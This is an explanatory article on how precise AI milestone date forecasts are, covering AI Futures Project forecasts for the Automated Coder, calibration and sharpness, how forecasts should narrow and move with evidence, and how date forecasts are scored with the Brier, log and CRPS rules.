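# When a more exact date in an AI forecast reflects real information

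## What makes a forecast of a date precise?

A forecast of an AI milestone is an estimate of when AI systems will first be able to do a particular thing, such as write software without human programmers or match top experts at nearly every intellectual task. Forecasters often gave these dates to the decade. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave roughly even odds that world-transforming AI would arrive by 2060, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By August 2026 Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, were giving dates to the month.

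A forecast that names a month sounds more exact than one that names a decade. Sometimes the forecaster has learned enough to justify the month, but it can also be false precision, which is a narrower span of dates, or a finer unit of time, than the forecaster's evidence or past record supports. It is hard to tell which from a single date, because it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

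### A date forecast is a distribution

A full forecast of a date is a probability distribution over time. It divides 100% probability among future years, with some left for "much later, or never". For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 8% in 2029, and 5% in each year of the 2030s, leaving 10% for later or never.

A percentile is the date by which the running total reaches a given probability. This forecaster's 10th percentile falls in spring 2027, since 2026 adds five percentage points and the first third of 2027 another five. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2031, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that date as after it. The 90th percentile is the end of 2039. The window is the span of dates between two stated percentiles, usually the 10th and the 90th. Here it is a little under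 13 years wide, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will fall inside it.

The mode is the most likely single year, which here is 2027. But the forecaster gives 2027 only a 15% chance, and the median is more than four years later. Unlike the median, the mode also depends on whether time is divided into years or longer periods. If it is divided into decades, the 2030s are most likely, with 50% against 40% for the rest of the 2020s. AI forecasts tend to be lopsided because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades if something goes unexpectedly badly. So the mode usually comes before the median, sometimes by years.

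A median can move while the window stays the same width. If the invented forecaster decides that everything will happen 18 months sooner, every percentile moves 18 months earlier and the window is still nearly 13 years wide. Kokotajlo moved his median for one coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but that change alone doesn't show whether he had become more certain. The window can also narrow while the median stays the same. If the forecaster comes to doubt the slow outcomes and pulls the 90th percentile in from 2039 to 2034, moving probability only among dates later than 2031, the window narrows by five years, but a newspaper that reports only medians would report no change.

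### Three things people mean by "more precise"

A more precise forecast can mean one with a narrower window of dates. This is the demanding sense of the word, because a forecaster who narrows the window is claiming that the event probably won't happen on any of the dates now outside it.

A forecast can also be more precise because it uses a finer unit, such as "May 2028" instead of "2028". Using a finer unit takes no extra evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple calculation that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about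 21 months, so the answer is May 2028. The calculation could have produced a month, or even a day, however shaky the three inputs were.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast of recent years, tells a month-by-month story of AI overtaking humans. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives that December. *AI 2027* also states that the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster, so a year's worth of progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The months make the story concrete, but readers can infer very little from them about how sure the forecasters were.

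The last meaning is a clearer definition of the event. "AGI by 2030" is vague because people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for different achievements. *AI 2027* alone has four milestones, each with its own date. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, an interviewer asked Lifland why the scenario had superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and he first asked which milestone the question was about.

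A milestone is clearer when someone can measure it. Many AI forecasts rely on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

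A forecast of when some AI will pass an eight-hour horizon is therefore clear about what would count, but its range of dates could still be very wide. The horizon measurement is also imprecise. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR calls its current measurements unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

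A useful definition of a milestone is not always a clear one. The AI Futures Project's main coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This is close to what one would want to know, but it depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face, so outsiders may find it hard to say in which month it was reached. Lifland and colleagues did clarify another part of the question. They had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for events such as a government slowing AI down, and they settled that the forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If regulation delays the Automated Coder until 2035, the delay will not make these forecasts wrong. Because the condition excludes one cause of delay, it can also narrow a forecast's window even if the forecaster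 knows nothing more about AI.

### Three windows for one milestone

In August 2026 the three authors published these percentiles for the arrival of the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
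| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

All three used the same units and the same definition, so the difference is in the width of their windows. They work together and share a model and most of their evidence, yet one window is about thirteen times as wide as another.

Almost all the disagreement is at the late end. The 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and the medians within 26 months, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Each author chose their own inputs for the shared model, and their own weights for three methods of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The three methods use METR time horizons, coding uplift, and AI companies' revenue, respectively. Each author then adjusted the result by judgement. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date.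 Lifland pushed his dates later, mostly to allow for mistakes and missing factors in the model.

Halstead's adjustment shows how much a small change in probability can move the far end of such a window. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Because the distribution has a long thin tail, this cut moved the 90th percentile from around 2035 to 2050.

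For this reason, the width of a window can mislead when comparing forecasters. A more useful comparison is the probability each of the three gives that there will still be no Automated Coder after April 2030. Kokotajlo gives 10%, Halstead a bit under 40%, and Lifland a bit under 50%. Halstead and Lifland are fairly close, even though their windows differ by 20 years, while Kokotajlo's probability is much lower. Anyone planning for the early 2030s should probably care more about this gap than about whether a tail ends in 2050 or 2070.

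The group has published a newer forecast since August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

### Calibration and sharpness

Kokotajlo's August forecast is the sharpest of the three. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and anyone can measure it as soon as the forecast is published, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many 80% windows, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them.

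One can check calibration in more detail by recording the percentile of each past forecast at which the outcome landed. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they pile up at both ends, the windows were too narrow, and if they bunch in the middle, the windows were too wide. A pile at only one end means the forecaster tends to predict dates that are too early or too late.

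A useful forecast needs both calibration and sharpness. A forecaster who names one exact day is perfectly sharp but nearly always wrong. Repeating the historical average can keep a forecaster calibrated for years, but such forecasts are of little use. The standard aim, as described in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

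They illustrated the point with a simulated weather problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number for the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome scattered around that number. One forecaster, the ideal one, saw the current state. A second knew only the long-run record and issued the same broad forecast every time. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds for the first and 90.7% for the second. The first forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide and the second's 4.65, so seeing the current state made the intervals almost 30% narrower without making them less reliable.

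Now suppose the second forecaster copies the width of those narrow intervals, still without looking at the sky. Under the same assumptions, the second forecaster's "90%" intervals would contain the outcome only about three times in four. This is false precision, and a reader could detect it only by checking how often each forecaster's intervals had contained the outcome.

The simulation also shows that flawed forecasts can be well calibrated. A third forecaster saw the current state but put half of each forecast's weight one unit too high or too low, at random. The errors cancelled over many rounds, and this forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.1% of the time. The intervals were 3.68 units wide, which was wider than necessary, so comparing sharpness exposed the fault in this case.

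Weather forecasters can be checked against thousands of outcomes, but the Automated Coder can arrive only once. If it arrives between June 2027 and April 2030, it will fall inside all three of the August windows. Even a calibrated forecaster should expect it to fall outside their window one time in five. So this one milestone cannot settle whether Kokotajlo's three-year window reflects better information than Lifland's 43-year one or just more confidence.

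### Why *AI 2027* was not a bet on 2027

After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, its authors added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year for superhuman AI at the time and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers had taken the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept 2027 as the story's year because it was still his most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that events go faster than in about 80% of the futures the group could imagine. That puts the story near the 20th percentile of arrival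 dates.

When the AI Futures Project published new forecasts around the start of 2026, several newspapers confused the mode with the median. They compared the new medians with the old modal year, 2027, and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but measuring from 2027 instead of his old median of 2028 made the delay look about a year longer than it was. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong and conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Both points seem fair. A year in a title is a strong signal, and readers need to know quite a lot about distributions to discount it properly.

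A detailed scenario also cannot be a prediction in the ordinary sense because all its details would have to come true together, and each added detail makes that less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For example, they had to give their fictional AIs some specific goals, and he recalled giving the ones they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

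Picking the most likely event at every step does not avoid this problem. Lifland gave the example of a month with a 3% chance of something extremely strange happening. The best guess for any such month is that nothing strange happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess produces a story with no strange events. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one is about two in three.

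## How should a forecast narrow as evidence arrives?

Forecasters who learn something relevant usually become more certain, so the range of dates they predict should tend to narrow. Probability theory also implies that a forecaster who expects new evidence to make them much more certain should expect it to move their central date, often by years.

### Why a narrowing forecast should also move

The condition is about variance, a measure of how spread out a forecast is. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible dates from the forecast's mean (its average date), with each date weighted by its probability in the forecast. Its square root, the standard deviation, is measured in years and is roughly how far off the forecaster expects the mean to be.

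Suppose a forecaster is about to receive a year of new evidence. They can't know what it will be, but they can imagine the possible results and the forecast they would make after each one. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the rule that connects today's forecast to those later ones, the law of total variance:

present variance = expected later variance + variance of the later mean

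The equation follows from splitting the gap between today's mean and the actual date into two parts: from today's mean to the later mean, and from the later mean to the actual date. Squaring the total gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero because a forecaster who uses the evidence properly has no remaining tendency to be too early or too late, whatever the later mean turns out to be. That leaves the two squares, whose averages are the two terms on the right of the equation.

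Suppose a forecaster has a mean date of 2035 with a standard deviation of 6 years, and expects next year's evidence to cut the standard deviation to 3 years. The present variance is 36 and the later variance will be 9, so the later mean must have a variance of 27, which is a standard deviation of about 5.2 years. The forecaster should expect their mean date to move by about that much, without knowing in which direction. If they knew that the evidence would push the date later on average, they could choose a later date now.

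Even a modest gain in certainty implies a large shift in the forecast's mean. A forecaster who expects the standard deviation to fall by only a tenth, from 6 years to 5.4, should still expect the mean to move by about 2.6 years. So it is inconsistent to say "I'll know much more in a year, but I'm sure my answer will still be about 2035".

A forecast that narrows over a single year without moving is weak evidence of a mistake. If the possible changes in its mean follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.2 years, the mean will move by less than a year about 15% of the time. But if a forecaster's windows keep narrowing across many questions while their dates hardly move, either the earlier windows were too wide or the later ones are too narrow.

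Liang also gives formulas for the case where the forecast and the errors in the evidence both follow bell curves. Under these formulas, evidence that halves a standard deviation of 6 years must be as informative as a fresh, independent estimate with a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The forecaster should then give that estimate three times as much weight as their old mean. One year's news about a milestone a decade away seems unlikely to be that informative.

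The law is awkward to apply to AI forecasts because it works with means. AI forecasters usually report medians, and a forecast that leaves some probability for "never" has no mean date. One way around this is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030.

### The same rule for yes-or-no questions

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1−p), counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The variance is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this variance to measure uncertainty in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. They prove that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty for a forecaster who updates correctly.

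When a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). A forecaster who uses all their evidence expects q to equal p on average, so this difference averages zero, both for a single step and when summed over any number of steps.

In one of their examples, a person watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

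Suppose a forecaster's probability that some milestone will arrive by 2030 goes from 20% to 60%, then 30%, then 90%. The changes are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, and their squares add up to a movement of 0.61. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), fell from 0.16 to 0.09, a drop of only 0.07. The forecast moved nearly nine times as much as that drop would suggest.

This looks like overreaction, but it could also be bad luck. The rule is about averages, and sound forecasters sometimes meet evidence that points one way and then the other. If the milestone then arrives, the forecast goes to 100% and total movement reaches 0.62. Starting from 20%, a perfect forecaster's movement should average 0.16 by the time the answer is known. Since movement can't be negative, it can reach 0.62 at most about a quarter of the time, or the average would be too high. A quarter is only an upper limit, but it is far too high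 to show that the forecaster overreacted. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2.07 is enough to reject correct updating with 95% confidence. Reaching that total would take more than eight swings between 25% and 75%.

It is even harder to show from one path that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, which could happen on any day. Suppose he starts with a 50% chance of lasting 100 days without one. If he does, a perfect observer's forecast rises from 50% to 100% in steps of under one percentage point, and the total movement is close to zero. The forecast moves sharply only if he makes a gaffe. Someone who saw only the winning path might wrongly conclude that the observer became certain without learning anything.

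The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. The excess movement was partly a stable habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An algorithm's live odds for 11,753 baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, moved about 5% too much after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

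Too much movement can come from overreacting to news or neglecting base rates, the long-run frequencies of similar events. Too little movement can come from underreacting or from confirmation bias, which in their model means giving too much weight to what one already believes. Confirmation bias is the more worrying fault in a forecaster whose dates are becoming more exact, because a strong form of it makes people too certain while their beliefs hardly move. Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is right, because someone who updates perfectly from mistaken assumptions about the world can also pass.

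Augenblick and Rabin extend the rule to forecasts of quantities, where the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. But they show that an observer can't tell from a series of means whether there is excess movement without knowing something about the spread. A mean that jumps between 2030 and 2040 every few months would be very odd for a forecaster with a standard deviation of two years, but unremarkable for one with a standard deviation of 50 years. So when forecasters publish only their central dates, readers can't judge whether they are changing their minds too much.

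### Windows that narrow because the event is closer

A window can also narrow without the forecaster becoming more skilled. For example, suppose a builder's projects usually take between half and twice as long as he says. When he estimates that 20 years of work remain, his window runs from 10 to 40 years away and is 30 years wide. When he estimates that 4 years remain, it runs from 2 to 8 years away and is 6 years wide. The window is now a fifth as wide, though he is no better at estimating.

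The builder's narrower window reflects real evidence about the finishing date, because he can see that most of the work is done. But it doesn't show that he has become a better forecaster. That would require his window to shrink faster than the remaining time, for example to between 3 and 6 years away when he thinks 4 years are left.

Other events give no sign that they are getting closer. The hazard of an event is its chance of happening per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a milestone depends on one lucky discovery, with a constant hazard of 10% a year, or a bit over 0.8% a month. The 10th percentile is then about one year away, the median about 7 years away and the 90th percentile about 23 years away, so the window is about 22 years wide. If five years pass without the discovery, every percentile moves five years later, and the window is still about 22 years wide.

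How much a forecast should narrow depends on what is delaying the event. If AI developers need to finish a long list of steps that outsiders can count, the range of likely dates should narrow as they finish them. If they need a single insight that could come next month or in 20 years, waiting does not narrow the range. Most AI milestones probably involve some of each.

### When good evidence widens a window

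Around the start of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. The project replied that its uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. The forecasters would probably become at least slightly more confident if their expected date moved earlier or stayed about the same, but they might become less confident if it moved later.

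An invented forecast shows how this works. A forecaster gives an 80% chance to a fast story, in which the milestone arrives around 2029, give or take a year. They give the other 20% to a slow story, in which it arrives around 2042, give or take 8 years. The overall mean is about mid-2031 and the standard deviation is 6.4 years. A year from now, the forecaster expects to have seen one of two kinds of result:

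| | Chance of this result | Probability of slow story afterwards | Change in mean | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 2 in 3 | 5% | about 2 years earlier | 3.5 years |
| Disappointing | 1 in 3 | 50% | about 4 years later | 8.6 years |

A disappointing result makes the forecaster less certain than before, even though they have learned something true and used it correctly. This is consistent with the law of total variance, which constrains the average over both results. The present variance of 40.6 equals the expected later variance of 33.0 plus the variance of the later mean, 7.6.

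In its reply, the AI Futures Project said delay can also bring uncertainty because computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years. Suppose forecasters are unsure whether a milestone needs two or four more units of progress. Their possible dates are two years apart if progress is one unit a year, but four years apart if it is half a unit a year.

Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi (2025), in *The Inherent Nonlinearity in Learning*, derive a general rule for how uncertainty changes when people receive a steady stream of noisy signals about something unknown. Each signal lowers the variance a little because it carries information. It also changes the variance in proportion to how surprising it is, multiplied by the forecast's third moment, the average cubed distance from the mean. Most AI forecasts have a long tail on the late side, which makes the third moment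 positive, so signs of delay raise the variance and signs of faster progress lower it. If the signs of delay are surprising enough, this increase exceeds the ordinary reduction from learning and the forecast widens. Dew-Becker and colleagues use the rule to explain stock prices, where the long tail is on the side of crashes and bad news makes investors less certain.

Evidence can also show that the world is less predictable than the forecaster assumed. A commenter on the blog post *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) gave election forecasting as an example. Another poll usually makes a forecaster more certain of the result. But if it shows that public opinion is more volatile than they thought, they should become less certain, because opinion could still shift a lot before election day. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might likewise make an AI forecaster who had assumed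 smooth progress less certain.

Some forecasting models can't widen their forecasts when new evidence arrives. Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, points out that if a model uses bell curves throughout, with a known amount of noise, each observation cuts the variance by an amount that doesn't depend on how surprising the observation is. Suppose the forecaster with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 6 years uses such a model, and a new estimate of 2075 arrives with a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The model moves the mean to 2065 and cuts the standard deviation to 3 years, though a sensible person would wonder whether either estimate was any good. When a model's window narrows by the same amount whatever the data turn out to be, its builder assumed the narrowing in advance.

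### When steady drift is rational

Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a good forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, but upward and downward moves don't have to be equally likely. A forecast can have a large chance of a small rise and a small chance of a large fall. A forecaster who goes from 60% to 63% to 69% to 72% may therefore be updating correctly, although many people would say the updates are too slow because any predictable change should already be part of the forecast.

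Lewis's example is the 2022 French presidential election. That January, a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. If Macron was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%, so the forecast needs no correction. Yet it will rise two times out of three, and if Macron goes on to win, the forecast's history may well look like a steady climb.

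Deadlines make drift even more common. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance that an event will happen before a fixed deadline is 63% with ten years to go, 39% with five and about 10% with one, so a sound forecaster keeps lowering the probability as long as the event hasn't happened. The mean date drifts too. Under the same hazard, it stays ten years away until the event happens. Each year has about a 90% chance of passing without the event, which moves the mean a year later. If the event does happen, the mean jumps earlier by almost a decade. A rational forecaster can therefore keep predicting for a long time that a technology is ten years away.

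In the example of the fast and slow stories, the forecast usually drifts in the other direction. The date has a two-in-three chance of moving about two years earlier and a one-in-three chance of moving about four years later, so the expected change is zero. Lewis notes that this pattern is typical of lopsided quantities. Most of the time, evidence confirms the most likely outcome and the mean moves towards it. Occasionally the evidence is unfavourable and the mean jumps towards the tail. A run of steadily earlier or steadily later AI dates therefore doesn't show that the forecasters were too slow to update.

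Some forecasters update too slowly, but it takes a long record to identify them. Lewis suggests looking at calibration across many questions. If someone's first forecasts are calibrated but their later ones become increasingly underconfident, they are probably not moving far enough in response to new evidence.

He also warns against giving too much credit to people whose opinions others later adopt. Imagine ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90%. An overconfident forecaster gives 99% to each, and nine of them happen. In those nine cases the crowd moves towards the forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of everyone. But on the Brier score, a penalty that runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for certain and wrong ones, the forecaster gets 0.196 and the crowd gets 0.180. Compared with the crowd, the forecaster loses more on the one miss than they gain on the other nine events.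 The same caution applies to crediting someone who named an early date for an AI milestone and then watched other forecasters' dates move closer to theirs.

### Good forecasters tend to take small steps

The best evidence on how skilled people update comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events and could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half, and used those habits to predict accuracy on the other.

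The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. People who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones (lower is better). People who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate.

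Making small updates and updating often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters began no better than anyone else but were much more accurate by the end. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so they were probably taking in more information.

Small updates were mostly a sign that a forecaster's first forecast was already good, so simply making updates smaller would not improve accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved it very slightly.

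This result is a little hard to reconcile with the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament. Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test and found excess movement of 0.074 per question among people who made large updates, but only 0.006 among those who made small ones. Poor first forecasts may explain both results. Someone whose first forecast is confident but wrong has to move a long way, which shows up as excess movement, and might still be more accurate after moving further.

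This may not apply to AI dates, because half of the tournament's questions lasted less than about three months, while a forecast of an AI milestone can run for decades. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their findings may not carry over to fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. A major AI release can be similarly informative, and a good forecaster might rightly make one large change after it.

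Whether a step is small also depends on how much certainty the forecaster expects to gain. Suppose someone updates monthly and expects the standard deviation of their forecast to fall from 6 years to 3 within a year. If the evidence arrives evenly, they should expect their mean to move about a year and a half each month, earlier or later. If they expect it to move only a month at a time, they should expect the standard deviation to still be 5.99 years at the end of the year.

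## How is a forecast of a date scored?

A narrow window is more useful than a wide one only if events keep falling inside it. Checking this requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, and the simplest rules reward the wrong things. If a judge measures only how far the event fell from the median, a three-year window and a 43-year window around the same median get the same score. If the judge awards the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer, forecasters can score better by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a large forecasting website, illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance would average 0.72 points a roll by forecasting 17%, and 0.80 by forecasting 5%.

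Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) sets out the mathematics of three such rules that suit dates: the Brier score, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

In an invented example, forecasters A and B each draw a bell curve in 2020 for the date of the same event. A's curve is centred on the middle of 2027 with a standard deviation of six months, so its 80% window is about 15 months wide. B's is centred on the start of 2029 with a standard deviation of three years, so its 80% window is nearly eight years wide.

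### The Brier score: will it happen by this date?

The Brier score needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the event will happen by the end of 2027. If p is the forecaster's probability and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

Brier score = (p − y)²

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. (Lewis's example of the overconfident forecaster used a version that also counts the error on "no", which doubles every score.)

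A's curve gives an 84% chance of the event by the end of 2027, and B's gives 37%. If the event happens in late November 2027, A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.40. If it happens at the start of 2030, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.14.

The result depends heavily on the deadline. A is practically certain that the event will happen by the end of 2035, and B is 99% sure, so a question with that deadline would hardly distinguish between them. A single deadline also doesn't test how a forecaster spread the probability on either side of it.

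### The log score and CRPS: when will it happen?

The other two scores use the whole curve. The log score is the natural logarithm of the density, f, that the forecast gave to the actual date, y:

log score = ln f(y)

Density is probability per unit of time. Forecaster A gave late November 2027 a density of 0.58 per year, so A's score is the natural logarithm of 0.58, which is −0.55. Higher scores are better. Measuring density per month instead would lower everyone's score by the same 2.5 points, so only the differences between forecasters' scores matter.

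CRPS starts from F(x), the probability that the event will have happened by date x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the event had happened by date x and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for "will it happen by x?", and the integral sums it over every possible deadline. The result is in years, and lower is better. For a forecaster who names a single date, CRPS is the number of years between that date and the actual one.

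For a bell curve the integral has an exact solution, which is one reason why *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), a guide to scoring software, can offer fast calculations. If s is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations between the centre and the outcome, then

CRPS = s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the running total of a standard bell curve. The two forecasters' scores are:

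| | Log score, event in late November 2027 | Log score, event at start of 2030 | CRPS, event in late November 2027 | CRPS, event at start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrow) | −0.55 | −12.7 | 0.24 years | 2.22 years |
| B (wide) | −2.08 | −2.07 | 0.86 years | 0.83 years |

### Why the log score is so hard on a narrow miss

A scores better than B on both measures if the event comes in 2027 and worse if it comes in 2030, but the log score penalizes the miss more heavily relative to the gain from a hit. On the log score, A gains about 1.5 points over B when it is right and loses about 10.7 when it is wrong, so A needs about seven hits to make up for one such miss. On CRPS, A gains 0.62 years and loses 1.39, so it needs a little over two hits.

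The difference comes from the shape of the bell curve. Its density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the logarithm falls with the square of the distance from the centre. The start of 2030 is five standard deviations from A's centre, which gives a log score penalty of 12.5 points. If the event came in mid-2032, ten standard deviations away, the penalty would be 50. CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance, so A's CRPS would rise from 2.2 years to 4.7. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) gives the log score a sensitivity to outliers of 2 and CRPS a sensitivity of 1.

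The penalty is fair if A meant the curve literally. Under that curve, an event should come five or more standard deviations late only about once in 3.5 million forecasts, and B gave the days around the start of 2030 about 42,000 times as much probability as A did. But hardly anyone who draws a bell curve has thought carefully about its tails, so the log score may penalize A for choosing a convenient shape.

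If A had moved 5% of the probability onto B's wider curve, A's log score would have dropped slightly after a hit, from −0.55 to −0.59, but risen after the miss from −12.7 to −5.1. A forecaster can therefore keep a window almost as narrow and still allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

A different weakness of CRPS is that it favours outcomes near the median even when the forecaster gave them almost no probability. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects to CRPS for this reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will come either around 2028 or around 2036, with equal probability and a standard deviation of a year in each case. The forecaster has practically ruled out 2032, but if the event comes then, their CRPS is 1.7 years, which is better than the 2.1 years they would get if it came in 2028. The log score seems to rank the two outcomes correctly,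 giving −8.9 for 2032 and −1.6 for 2028.

According to the same work, the log score doesn't depend on the scale used for time. Many AI forecasters think in multiples, such as "between half and twice as long as my estimate". Restating two forecasts on that kind of scale doesn't change the gap between their log scores, but it can change which one has the better CRPS.

Even with unlimited data, evaluators have to choose which scoring rule to use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a perfect forecaster beats everyone in the long run under any proper score, but different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. CRPS roughly measures what matters to planners who lose about twice as much from a two-year error as from a one-year error. If planners instead want to know whether they can safely ignore 2030, the log score is more useful.

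### How Metaculus scores dates

Metaculus chose the log score over the Brier score because it separates forecasters better when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%. Metaculus also considered scores that reward near misses, as CRPS does. Users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and Metaculus kept the log score.

Each date question has a range, such as 2020 to 2040. Metaculus measures density relative to the range, so that a flat forecast has a density of 1 throughout. Its Baseline score is

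100 × (ln f(y) − ln b) / 2

where b is the density of a know-nothing forecast. If both ends of the range are closed, b is 1. An open end means that the event could fall beyond it, and the know-nothing forecast puts 5% there, so b is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two.

Suppose A and B entered their curves on a Metaculus question running from 2020 to 2040, with the late end open. For an event in late November 2027, A would score about +125 and B +48. For an event at the start of 2030, A would score about −227 and B +49. Metaculus adds 0.01 to every density, and without that floor A's loss would be more than twice as large. With the floor, A needs fewer than four hits to make up for the miss, instead of seven. Metaculus therefore penalizes overconfidence less than the pure log score does.

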